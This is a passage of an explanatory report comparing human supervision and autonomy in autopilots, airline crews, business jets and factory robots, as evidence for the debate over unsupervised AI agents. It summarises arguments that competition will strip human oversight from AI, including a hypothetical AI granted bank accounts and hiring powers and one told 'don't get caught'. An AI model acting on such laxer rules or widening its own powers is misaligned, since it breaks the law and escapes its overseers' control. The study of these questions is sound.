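# Did buyers choose supervised or fully autonomous machines? The record from autopilots to AI agents

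## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Automation means giving a machine a task that people used to do. Automated machines have always varied in how much they do alone, from those that work only while an operator stands beside them to those that run all night in an empty building. AI agents have reopened the question of whether buyers prefer supervised or autonomous machines. An agent is software that contains one or more AI models and takes actions as well as producing answers. It edits files, runs programs, fills in web forms and spends money. Its owner can make it ask before every step or leave it to complete a task unsupervised.

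Some writers on AI risk expect competition to push owners to let agents run unsupervised, which they see as one way people could lose control of important decisions. Others expect customers to keep choosing machines they can limit and stop. Buyers have faced similar choices with autopilots, factory robots, elevators and trading software, so their past choices are at least some evidence about which group is right.

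### Two predictions about buyers

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect people to stay in charge of advanced AI, mainly for commercial reasons. They expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking on them. They think firms will always be tempted to let a system carry out a larger task from end to end, but will hold back because the work would be harder to inspect and correct, and therefore riskier. They write, "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They think regulation should strengthen this existing market tendency.

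They also concede that most of the benefit of automation disappears if a person must review and approve every action. Either the person starts approving actions without really checking them, or a less safe competitor takes the business. So they favor controls that don't need a person to approve each action. A circuit breaker stops operations when a reading passes a safety threshold. The "least privilege" rule, from computer security, gives a system access only to what its task requires. Designers can also make actions reversible, and use monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong.

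Narayanan and Kapoor's history of industrial safety further qualifies their forecast about market forces. They write that meatpackers, steamboat operators, mine owners and early aviation companies all raced to the bottom on safety because they could push the costs onto other people, and because customers and workers could not easily judge the danger. The races ended when regulation made the companies pay. For AI, their main example is self-driving cars, where they think the more careful firm has done better. Given the industrial history, the forecast should hold where whoever runs the machine also pays for its mistakes, but it is much less reassuring elsewhere.

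Narayanan (2026) kept to this position in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine-learning conference, calling the framework correct unless some discontinuity intervenes, such as AI systems that improve themselves. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) is in slight tension with the forecast. It describes an industry that aims "almost entirely" at replacing human labour, partly because of economic incentives and partly because of the culture of computer science. That claim is about what developers build, and customers may want something else, but they can only choose among the machines on sale.

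Gwern Branwen argues the opposite in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a response to Holden Karnofsky's suggestion that advanced AI could remain a "tool" like Google Maps, which works out a good route and lets the driver decide whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on it. Branwen thinks buyers will prefer the agent, partly because it is faster. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the slowest remaining step sets the pace of a process once the other steps have been sped up. Suppose a person takes a minute to approve an action that the machine takes a minute to perform. Dropping the approval doubles output. If a better machine performs the action in one second, dropping the approval multiplies output by 61. The person works as well as before, but the firm now gives up far more output by keeping the approval step. Branwen therefore expects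 firms to accept an AI that is worse than a person in several respects, provided it is much faster or cheaper, and mentions the trading firm Knight Capital as one that could not keep many people in the loop.

Supervisors also make mistakes. Branwen's example is "advanced chess", in which each human player gets help from a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players well below that level won by choosing among several programs' suggestions. By Branwen's account, human errors, even clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games from around 2007. Human oversight did make the result worse in these games, but chess is an exceptionally favourable setting for a machine because the rules are complete, the goal never changes and a lost game hurts nobody.

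The last part of the economic argument is that people buy software for the result it gives them. People who use driving directions, for example, want to reach their destination. Branwen's essay therefore concludes that autonomous agents "are what we and the free market want". It allows that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop adoption, and that buyers will reject agents that are considerably worse than tools. It also relies on military drones for its evidence that human approval erodes under pressure of work, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis.

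*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) extends the argument from human approval to the limits on what an AI system may do. In the paper's hypothetical story, people check an AI system's output carefully at first. After months or years without a correction, the firm drops the checks to save money. A company whose AI has spent a year producing advertisements from detailed descriptions then finds it more efficient to ask simply for "a new marketing campaign". The system needs wider powers to carry out such a vague instruction, so the company lets it use bank accounts, direct other AI systems, and hire and fire people. In this story, firms that refuse to make these changes lose to their competitors.

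Hendrycks expects the rules to weaken in the same way. A system told "never break the law" has fewer options than one told "don't get caught", so the laxer system will tend to earn more, and others will copy it. The paper's historical evidence gives this prediction limited support because it mostly concerns how researchers build AI. They moved from rule-based programs that people could inspect, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to neural networks that performed better but that even their makers do not fully understand. Researchers did give up a safety property for performance, but that is little evidence of whether a customer with a working product will remove its spending cap.

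### Where they actually disagree

A good deal of the dispute comes down to a sum that any buyer could do. Let *w* be the cost of supervision per task, in wages and delay. Let *p* be the number of errors per task that the supervisor prevents, minus any that the supervisor causes. Let *L* be the loss from one error, and *s* the share of that loss that falls on the buyer. Dropping the supervisor pays when

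*w* > *p* × *L* × *s*

Suppose supervision costs $2 a task and prevents one error in every thousand tasks, and each error costs $5,000. Supervision then prevents an average of $5 in losses per task, so a buyer who bears the whole loss keeps the supervisor. If the buyer bears only 30% of the loss, supervision saves the buyer $1.50 a task, which is less than it costs, so the buyer drops the supervisor even though the machine is just as dangerous.

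Narayanan and Kapoor expect errors to be frequent and expensive, and want regulation to raise *s* where it is low. Branwen expects *w* to rise as machines get faster and *p* to fall as they get better, perhaps below zero, as in chess. Hendrycks adds that firms that don't act on this calculation lose ground to those that do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in a position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that companies tell users of AI agents to check the work but give them almost no means of doing so, and that long use of automation erodes the skills a supervisor needs. If they are right, *p* can be small even when a machine errs often, because the buyer pays for a supervisor but gets very little supervision.

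Narayanan and Kapoor, Branwen and Hendrycks all expect approval of every action to fade wherever the machine works well, so finding that it faded in some industry would not settle their disagreement. Limits on the machine are a better test because their costs are different. Once set, a spending cap costs almost nothing per task unless it blocks an action that would have made money. Narayanan and Kapoor's position depends on buyers keeping such limits, while Hendrycks's depends on buyers loosening them.

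### Supervision, limits, authority and goals

The question of whether a machine is "bounded or autonomous" treats several separate properties as a single scale. A washing machine is about as autonomous as a machine gets, in one sense of the word, because its owner can load it, press a button and leave the house with nobody watching it. Yet nobody is frightened of it, and it works within tight limits: the heater has a maximum temperature, the valve shuts at a set water level, and the program ends after an hour or two. It also has only one job, which it finishes. The owner can cancel the wash but cannot open the door while the drum is full of water.

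Most people use "autonomous" to mean unsupervised. In supervised automation, a machine does the task while a person watches and can step in. The strictest form is step-by-step approval, in which a person must accept each action before the machine takes it. In unattended automation, the machine does the whole task with nobody assigned to watch it continuously, and "fully autonomous" need not mean more than this.

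Bounded automation keeps a machine within set limits of space, time, money or authority, whether or not anyone is watching. The machine enforces hard limits, such as a washing machine's door lock, and its operator cannot exceed them in normal use. A note on the lid asking people not to wash rugs is a soft limit, because the machine does not enforce it.

Override authority is a person's right and technical ability to overrule the machine. A worker who is allowed to stop the line but cannot reach the button lacks it, as does one who can reach the button but would lose the job for pressing it. A kill switch, worked by a person or an automatic trigger, stops a system at once. Someone who has only a kill switch has narrow override authority, because they can end the work but cannot redirect it.

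Finally, some goals have an end, such as "wash this load", while open-ended goals, such as "increase profit", have no finishing point and no fixed list of permitted means. Hendrycks draws the same contrast between "make this layout more efficient" and "find new ways to make money". An agent could pursue profit while a manager approves every payment, which would make it heavily supervised but open-ended, whereas a washing machine runs unsupervised toward a goal that has an end. Giving up supervision therefore doesn't commit a buyer to giving up anything else, so each property needs to be checked separately in the older cases.

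### Two scales of automation

Engineers have more often used a single scale of automation. The most influential one comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Divers were nearing the greatest depths they could survive, computers were getting small and cheap, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do varied work on the seabed without human help. Engineers therefore had to decide how to divide the work between a person at the surface and a computer.

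The ladder has ten levels in the condensed form that later authors usually reprint. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, which is step-by-step approval. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only on request, and at level 9 only if its program calls for it. At level 10 it acts without involving the person at all.

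Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than he expected. The levels describe well who decides and who is told about it, but they don't cover how much damage the machine could do, how long it may run or what its goal is. Level 7 would roughly describe both a washing machine that beeps at the end of its cycle and an agent that moves a company's money around all night and sends a summary in the morning.

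For AI agents, the most directly relevant scale is in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which sorts agents by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the user still does or controls | Examples, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Makes the plan; the agent acts only on request or with approval | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work; can take over at any point | OpenAI Operator |
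| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences; can ask for changes but may be unable to take over | Gemini Deep Research |
| 4 | Approver | Clears obstacles and signs off on consequential actions | Devin, Manus |
| 5 | Observer | Reads activity logs; has an emergency off-switch and nothing else | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

Their main claim is that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. They illustrate this with one agent, keeping its model, its tools and the user's request the same at every level. The user wants a report on the economic effects of generative AI. At level 1 the user runs the research and the agent suggests search terms. At level 3 the agent drafts a plan, and the user can send it back for changes. At level 4 it shows the plan for information only, then interrupts the user when it meets a login screen. At level 5 it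 delivers a finished report. If their claim is right, better models do not by themselves force anyone to a higher level, and whoever picks the level has made a choice that can be studied. Both of their level 5 examples were research systems, while the commercial products in their list stopped at level 4.

Level 4 falls between supervised and unattended automation because nobody watches the agent continuously, but certain actions need a person's approval. Feng and colleagues warn that users who lose interest approve actions without reading them, and that the agent may fail to recognise which actions are consequential. They also point out that an agent that can earn revenue with one click of approval from its user poses similar risks to one that needs no approval.

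The same authors separate autonomy from agency, which is roughly the range of things an agent is able to do. An agent that may run all day without supervision but has only a calculator has more autonomy and far less agency than one that has many powerful tools but constantly stops to ask for advice. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) builds a second five-level scale on that distinction, and adds that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who approved it. For example, a manager's approval does not make a deleted database recoverable. Risk managers have begun to use the user-role levels too. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts all five, with stricter governance controls at the higher ones.

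### What counts as a market choice

Many machines in use today have limits and human supervisors, but this is weak evidence of what buyers want. An owner may fit a guard to a machine only because the law requires it. In this report, a mandate is a limit imposed by law, a regulator or a labour agreement. A limit counts as a market choice only if buyers adopted it without a mandate or kept it after the mandate ended. Likewise, where a rule forbids unattended machines, their absence is not evidence about demand for them.

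A buyer who keeps a supervisor because the machine cannot yet do the job alone has not chosen supervision over autonomy. The most informative periods are therefore those when an unattended machine worked, was for sale and was legal. Lawsuits and insurance premiums are harder to classify. They are not mandates, because the buyer can still drop the limit and pay, but they come from the legal system and raise the buyer's share of the losses. A limit that survives only because of them is a market choice that depends on that legal pressure, and is probably the kind Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

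The buyer is whoever decides to purchase and deploy the machine, and is often neither its user nor the person it may harm. For example, a landlord may buy a washing machine that a tenant uses and that could flood the neighbour downstairs. If the landlord chooses a model without a leak sensor to save money, that is a market choice in which the neighbour had no part.

Four questions follow for each of the older technologies, and for AI agents after them:

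1. What was limited: supervision, the machine's reach, a person's authority to overrule it, or its goal?
2. Who imposed the limit: the buyer, the seller, a regulator or a union?
3. Who bore the losses when the machine went wrong?
4. What did buyers do when they were free to choose?

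## Airliners: smaller crews, and pilots who keep the final say

An airliner's autopilot moves the controls to hold the height, heading and speed that the pilots select, or to follow a route they have entered in a flight computer. On a typical flight it does most of the flying between the climb and the approach, and at suitably equipped airports it can land the aircraft in fog. The pilots watch what it does and take over when they want to. Autopilots are a standard example of supervised automation, and pilots have continued to supervise them even as they improved greatly over the decades.

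The law is a major reason airline pilots keep the final say. In the United States, 14 CFR 91.3 makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and "the final authority" on its operation. In an emergency, that pilot may break the flight rules as far as the emergency requires. 14 CFR 25.1329, a design rule for airliners, gives pilots a way to overrule the autopilot by requiring a quick-disconnect control on each pilot's control wheel or its equivalent. US airline rules also require at least two pilots. Europe requires two on commercial flights in any turbojet, and in other aeroplanes with more than nine passenger seats.

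Airlines must follow these rules, so the two-pilot cockpit alone doesn't show what they want. The history of the third crew member is more informative, because US airlines argued over that position for about sixteen years after the regulator stopped automatically requiring it.

### The fight over the third seat

A long-range airliner of the 1940s might carry five people on the flight deck: two pilots, a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer. Better voice radio made the radio operator unnecessary. Navigators lasted on ocean routes until airlines fitted Doppler radar and then, from around 1970, inertial navigation, which calculates an aircraft's position from its accelerations. That left the two pilots and the flight engineer, who sat behind them at a panel of engine, fuel and electrical instruments.

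*Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) gives the best record of the dispute over a third crew member. According to the report, Pan American began carrying a mechanic on some aircraft in 1933 to make repairs in flight or at remote airfields. By 1947 domestic airlines no longer needed such repairs, and most of them opposed a third crew member, as did every manufacturer except Lockheed. The pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), wanted one because traffic was growing and four-engined aircraft were complicated. The government agreed with the union and from 1948 required a flight engineer on transports weighing more than 80,000 pounds, so the first American jet airliners, the Boeing 707 and Douglas DC-8, needed a crew of three.

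In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight rule with an assessment of workload and approved the DC-9 for two pilots. It approved the Boeing 737 for two in 1967. An airline could now legally fly a 737 with a crew of two, but its contract with its pilots might require three. Federal arbitrators imposed a third crew member on United Airlines in 1970, and Western, Wien and Frontier followed. Aloha Airlines won the right to use two in 1971 because it flew in fair weather and light traffic. Frontier's pilots accepted two in 1976. Wien's pilots went on strike in 1977 when the company cut the third job, and the dispute lasted until 1979, when a presidential board got both sides to accept two. By then, only United and Western still flew 737s with three.

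The argument resumed in 1980, when the FAA approved the DC-9-80, a larger DC-9, for two pilots. Boeing was also planning two-pilot cockpits for its new 757 and 767. President Reagan gave the question to a panel of three: McLucas, a former head of the FAA; Drinkwater, who ran aircraft operations at a NASA research centre; and Leaf, an Air Force general.

Advocates of three-person crews argued that a third person gave an extra margin when something unexpected happened, such as a failure in bad weather or a pilot falling ill. Most did not claim that two-pilot aircraft were unsafe, and ALPA did not need to show that they were. Advocates also said that the automation was less reliable than manufacturers claimed and often added work, and that a third crew member could help spot other aircraft. ALPA had detailed complaints about how the FAA had tested the DC-9-80. It said the agency had not properly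 measured mental workload and had relied on test pilots when it should have included ordinary airline pilots.

Manufacturers, airlines and many pilots, however, supported two-pilot crews. Two-pilot jets had been flying since the mid-1960s, and by 1980 they made up about 24% of the scheduled US airline fleet and 42% of its passenger departures. Their share of departures was higher because airlines used them on short routes. That year, US certified-route passenger flights had no fatal accidents in more than four million operations, with either size of cockpit crew. Some supporters thought a third person could make matters worse, because someone with too little to do gets bored and distracts the others.

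The panel's staff compiled their own database of 230 accidents and worked out the rates for each crew size.

| US scheduled passenger jets, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

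Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and turbulence injuries on Boeing 747s accounted for most of it. The last row favours three-person crews. Only 74 of the accidents were crew-related, and the official investigators had not considered whether crew size mattered in any of them. The results of earlier studies had depended heavily on which accidents the analyst left out. When the panel reapplied the FAA's exclusion rules to the FAA's data, it excluded 50 more accidents, and a statistically significant advantage for two-person crews disappeared.

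Some evidence favoured the union. Two-person crews reported straying from their assigned altitude significantly more often than three-person crews. In near-collisions where a three-person crew reported seeing the other aircraft in time to avoid it, the third crew member had seen it first in 37% of cases. The panel gave this evidence little weight because the reports were voluntary and unverified. That is a good reason to distrust the altitude comparison. The 37% is harder to dismiss, although one of the pilots might have seen the other aircraft a moment later.

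McLucas and colleagues concluded unanimously that a third crew member on the DC-9-80 "would not be justified in the interest of safety", and said the same of the 757, the 767 and the Airbus A310 as designed. Their data could not rule out a small benefit from a third person. Their stronger argument was that there were better ways to address the union's concerns. Because distractions affect crews of any size, McLucas and colleagues recommended keeping cabin problems and unnecessary radio calls out of the cockpit. They also wanted collision-avoidance equipment quickly.

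The decision came just in time to change the crew size on Boeing's new 757 and 767. Boeing had planned to equip the first 767s for a crew of three. Eastern Air Lines, the first customer for the 757, had agreed under union pressure to keep a third crew member, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. Both types instead became two-pilot aircraft. Boeing still offered a three-person cockpit on the 767, but only the Australian airline Ansett flew it that way, and it did so because of its unions. When the 747-400 entered service in 1989, even the largest airliner on sale needed only two pilots.

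The flight engineer's seat was a mandate, judged by whether buyers kept it once they were free to drop it. The government first required it, labour agreements then preserved it, and it is hard to find an airline that kept it for its own reasons. Airlines that dropped the seat still had two pilots supervising the autopilot, because much of the engineer's job had been running the fuel, electrical and pressurisation systems, and automation took over that work.

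### Hard and soft limits in a steep turn

Airbus and Boeing both wanted two-pilot cockpits but disagreed about how far a computer should be able to restrain the pilots. In the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, the pilot's sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. This arrangement, called fly-by-wire, lets the manufacturer program the computers to block a pilot's command. Boeing also used fly-by-wire in the 777, introduced in 1995, but let the pilot override the computers' limits.

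An A320 pilot who has to turn hard left to avoid another aircraft pushes the stick left, and the aircraft rolls. If the pilot lets go at up to 33 degrees of bank, the aircraft holds that angle. Beyond 33 degrees, it holds the bank only while the pilot keeps the stick over, and rolls back to 33 degrees when the pilot lets go. Even with the stick pushed all the way over, the roll stops at 67 degrees. A level turn at that angle loads the wings with about two and a half times the aircraft's weight, the load the structure must withstand in service.

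In a 777 the pilot turns a control wheel, and the first part of the manoeuvre feels much the same. At about 35 degrees of bank the wheel starts to push back, and if the pilot relaxes, the aircraft returns to 30. A pilot who keeps turning against the resistance can go past 67 degrees, because the computers set no hard limit on the bank angle.

The A320 therefore places a hard limit on the pilot and the 777 a soft one, whereas the usual worry about automation is how to limit the machine. Both captains have the same final authority in law, but the Airbus captain has slightly less technical ability to use it.

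The case for the hard limit is that a frightened pilot can move the stick all the way at once and get the strongest manoeuvre the aircraft can safely make. When a US Airways A320 lost both engines and came down in the Hudson River in 2009, US investigators found that this protection had let the captain hold the stick fully back without stalling. They also found that the software had softened his nose-up commands just before the aircraft hit the water, so the accident gives both sides some evidence.

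Boeing's approach allows for emergencies that designers didn't foresee. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines 747 recovered from a dive of about 30,000 feet by pulling roughly twice the load the aircraft was designed for. A hard limit might have prevented the recovery, although Airbus's defenders can reply that it might also have prevented the dive.

Hard limits also depend on accurate measurements. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes on an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The computers switched to a mode without the usual stall protection, one of the pilots held the nose up, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the sea with 228 people on board.

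### What sales of the A320 and 737 can show

Airlines have been able to choose either design, since regulators approved both. According to the data firm Cirium, the A320 family overtook the 737 family as the most-delivered jetliner in October 2025, when each had passed 12,000 deliveries. That is weak evidence that airlines prefer Airbus's design, because they also compare price, fuel use and delivery dates, and usually save money by staying with the type their pilots already fly. Some of the largest airlines, including American, Delta and United, fly both.

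The comparison is also a poor match for the question because most 737s have conventional controls, with cables running to the control surfaces. An airline that prefers an A320 to a 737 is therefore not choosing between hard and soft versions of the same protection. The 737 is also an older design that Boeing has updated several times.

Airbus has sold 12,000 aircraft with software that can refuse a pilot's command, so airlines cannot object to it strongly. They have not insisted on it either, since they kept buying 737s, which lack it. Both families require two pilots, so their sales do not show whether airlines want fewer.

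### MCAS: automation that pilots did not know they had

Pilots can supervise only the systems they know about. The engines on Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted higher and further forward. This made the nose rise more easily in some steep manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors. When a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

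MCAS read one sensor at a time. If the pilot countered it with the trim switches on the control wheel, it could start again five seconds later. On older 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the tail from trimming the nose down. Boeing disabled that safeguard for MCAS because the software had to work while a pilot was pulling back. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. An FAA group agreed to the omission without knowing that Boeing had made the system considerably more powerful.

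In October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX repeatedly triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than twenty times before the crew lost control, and all 189 people on board died. Boeing then told airlines about the system and reminded them that two switches would cut power to the electric motor that moved part of the tail. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew facing the same fault used those switches, but at high speed they could not turn the manual wheel meant to replace the motor. They appear to have restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crash killed 157 people. The second crew had information that the first lacked, but neither could fully override MCAS.

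MCAS is weak evidence about what buyers want from automation, because airlines did not know they were buying it. However, they had asked for a new 737 that their existing pilots could fly with very little training, which encouraged the secrecy. A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the 737 MAX required simulator training. Describing MCAS as a new function would have made that requirement more likely.

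Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide after crashes killed 346 people, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months. Boeing's revised software compares two sensors, acts only once each time the nose goes too high, and cannot push the nose down with more force than a pilot can counter. The FAA required these limits, along with simulator training for pilots.

### One pilot awake, one asleep

Manufacturers now want to reduce the crew again, for part of the flight. Under a proposal called extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly the cruise alone while the other slept. Long flights now carry three or four pilots so that they can take turns resting, and under the proposal they might need fewer. Reuters reported in 2021 that Cathay Pacific was working with Airbus on such a plan for the A350 but had not committed to using it.

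The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace centres to assess whether flying with one pilot at the controls would be as safe as flying with two. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They drew on interviews, a large survey and simulator experiments in which the sleeping pilot was away from the cockpit for 150 minutes. EASA does not formally endorse the contractors' conclusion.

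One problem is that a pilot returning from rest can be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking. The experiments barred that pilot from making decisions for the first 15 minutes, but most participants found this hard to obey once something had gone wrong, especially if the captain was the one waking up. Another problem is noticing that the pilot at the controls has fallen ill. An earlier simulation suggested that a colleague takes about 90 seconds on average to notice, and a colleague can spot sweating or odd behaviour and ask what is wrong. Sensors that track eyes or heartbeats do not yet detect illness as reliably.

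The researchers also found no full replacement for a second pilot who checks the first one's decisions. During one simulated failure, a pilot flying alone made a mistake in choosing an airport to divert to, and nobody corrected it until the other pilot came back and they worked through the decision together. This is probably the best argument pilots' unions have for keeping two people at the controls. They can accept that automation flies the aircraft well and still want a second person for the decisions it leaves to the crew. A lone pilot also could not leave the seat to use the toilet, which healthy pilots do about every two hours on average.

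Operators can reasonably answer some of these concerns by pointing out that European rules already allow flights to have only one alert pilot at times. One pilot may nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover, while the other flies. Earlier cuts in crew size also drew warnings, yet accident rates kept falling. That history is only partly reassuring, because the two pilots who remained after airlines removed the flight engineer could still check each other, and a lone pilot would have no one else in the cockpit to do so.

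Rutten and colleagues had little evidence on the equipment that might close the gap, because manufacturers did not give them details of some planned systems. Their phrase "cannot be demonstrated" is therefore a weaker claim than "is less safe". Assuming that the legal limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same, they expected the change to bring no economic benefit, only the cost of new equipment and training. Airlines would get the savings they want only if regulators also relaxed those limits.

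### The Citation owners who flew alone

Some private owners have had the chance to drop the second pilot, though airlines have not. Cessna certified some versions of its Citation 500 series, a family of small business jets, under the rules for small aeroplanes, which let one pilot fly them with the right equipment. It certified the others under the rules for transport aircraft, which require two pilots. In 1984 the FAA began granting exemptions that let a single pilot fly the two-pilot versions. The agency said at the time that it had no data showing a loss of safety, and that operators would gain flexibility and save money.

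Owners used the exemptions for more than forty years. The FAA ended them at the end of September 2026 through its *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026). A review begun in 2024 had found incomplete records, training in the wrong kind of simulator, and improper flight checks, some with falsified paperwork. The FAA examined 14 exemption holders in one category of training provider, and 13 of them lost their exemption or could not renew it because they had broken its conditions or had not answered the agency's questions.

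The design of the exemptions was partly to blame. The FAA had given them to training companies, which taught and tested the pilots and then had no further involvement with them. A pilot might not learn that the exemption had ended. The FAA had replaced a simple two-pilot requirement with a set of conditions that nobody checked on each flight.

The FAA also noted that over 18 years, exempted Citations with one pilot had accidents at about twice the rate of Citations approved for one pilot from the start. Ryan (2026) pointed out in *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* that the agency calculated this rate per aircraft, without accounting for how many hours each one flew. The comparison group also included different and mostly newer models. More importantly, both groups had a single pilot, so the comparison doesn't measure how much a second one would have helped.

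In October, FAA head Bryan Bedford told a business aviation convention that the accident record of the exempted single-pilot flights was more than twice that of two-pilot operations, according to AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026). That would be the right comparison, but the notice uses a different one.

The FAA also named two recent crashes. One near San Diego in May 2025 killed six people and injured eight on the ground, six months after the pilot received an improper check. The other killed all seven people aboard a Citation at Statesville, North Carolina, that December. The aircraft required a qualified co-pilot but did not have one. Investigators have not yet determined the cause of either crash.

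Owners and operators want the exemptions back. *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that two of their groups asked for a 90-day pause and a joint working group. They argued that the FAA could pursue the training companies that had broken the rules without grounding pilots who had followed them, and that it had not released the accident data needed to check its conclusion. By late October they were proposing another route. *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026) describes a plan to combine extra training with supplemental type certificates, which approve changes to an existing aircraft design. Bedford was open to discussing the plan.

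The owners' choice is better evidence of demand than anything the airlines can offer. Many owners chose to fly without a second pilot when the law allowed it, and their representatives are now fighting to keep that option. An owner who flies alone is the first person at risk, so the choice can't be explained simply by someone else bearing the losses. Those owners may have judged the added danger to be small, or thought the convenience was worth it. Still, they all kept one pilot as a supervisor and removed only the second.

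### A machine that lands without a pilot

Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, sells a system for small aircraft called Emergency Autoland. It does only emergency landings and needs no pilot once it has started. It chooses an airport, flies there, announces itself over the radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. A pilot or passenger can start it with one button, and it starts by itself in some emergencies.

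Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks. Autoland, which had started automatically, broadcast a message to air traffic control that the pilot was incapacitated. Both pilots were in fact conscious, which was not the situation the designers had imagined, and they left Autoland on until it had landed the aircraft near Denver.

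The operator's explanation appears in King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. The aircraft was in cloud over mountains, with ice forming, and the crew did not know why cabin pressure had failed. The pilots were ready to take over but used their emergency authority under 14 CFR 91.3, the rule that keeps pilots in charge of the aircraft, to let Autoland continue. They needed that authority because the aircraft's flight manual allows Autoland only when a pilot is incapacitated.

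The pilots could only cancel Autoland or leave it running. The Air Current reported that one of them said over the radio that they could talk only on the emergency frequency, and someone else replied that changing the frequency would mean cancelling the landing. Autoland also cannot abandon an approach and try again, and the manual did not tell pilots this. Garmin had designed Autoland for people who could do nothing, so the company had spent less time on what a conscious pilot might want.

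That assumption also made the product affordable. Automatic landing systems on airliners need two or three sets of key equipment, and a catastrophic failure must be rarer than once in a billion flight hours. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that meeting such requirements in full would have made Autoland too expensive for most small-aircraft owners. The FAA accepted a lower standard because the alternative was an aircraft with nobody able to fly it. The King Air crew therefore relied on a machine whose safety case did not cover their situation. If the landing had gone wrong, the pilots would almost certainly have taken the blame.

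Owners are buying Autoland. More than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models had it by October 2026, according to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026), and the Colorado landing was still its only recorded emergency use. Some of those owners had little say, because Cirrus makes it standard on new aircraft. But no regulator requires it, and King Air owners can pay to have it added. These buyers were willing to install a system that can fly and land the aircraft by itself, on condition that it is used only in an emergency and that a pilot can switch it off.

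### How much of the second pilot is mandate

In a smaller case, German airlines also stopped requiring an extra person in the cockpit once the choice was theirs. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing everyone aboard. Within days EASA recommended that two people be in the cockpit at all times, which usually meant a flight attendant stepping in when a pilot left. The following year it let airlines decide after assessing the risks. Lufthansa and other German airlines dropped the practice in 2017. They said, and may well have been right, that it had not improved safety and that opening the cockpit door more often carried its own risks.

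Together with the third seat and the Citations, this suggests that airlines keep a second pilot mostly because they are required to. If regulators allowed one pilot at the controls during cruise and relaxed the limits on working hours, some long-haul airlines would probably make the change within a few years. Others might hold back. A crash would drive away customers, and it would be very hard to defend in court if only one pilot had been at the controls. Unions could also require a second pilot in their contracts, as they once did with a third. McLucas and colleagues similarly wrote in 1981 that it was not in the airlines' interest to remove crew members they needed for safety.

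Citation owners and Autoland buyers kept a person in charge. Airlines might want to do the same, but the evidence can't show this yet, because nobody has been able to sell them a certified passenger jet that flies without a pilot.

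## Industrial robots: unattended work inside a fence

Factories, unlike airlines, have been able to buy machines that work alone since the 1960s. A typical industrial robot is a jointed arm that repeats a programmed series of movements. At a Michigan factory in 1984, one robot took castings out of a die-casting machine, cooled them in a tank and put them in a trimming press. The cycle had 27 steps and took about a minute, according to CDC's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, which federal safety researchers wrote after the robot killed a man. In normal operation, nobody had to approve the robot's movements.

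A safety rail with a gate stood around the robot. A barrier like that limits where a robot can do harm, whether or not anyone is supervising. The fence is often the reason nobody has to watch, because an arm that swings at the wrong moment will hit only equipment. Mining companies similarly keep people off the roads their driverless trucks use.

### How factories came to fence robots

General Motors began using the first factory robot, a Unimate, at a die-casting plant in New Jersey in 1961. The United States had no safety standard written specifically for robots until 1986.

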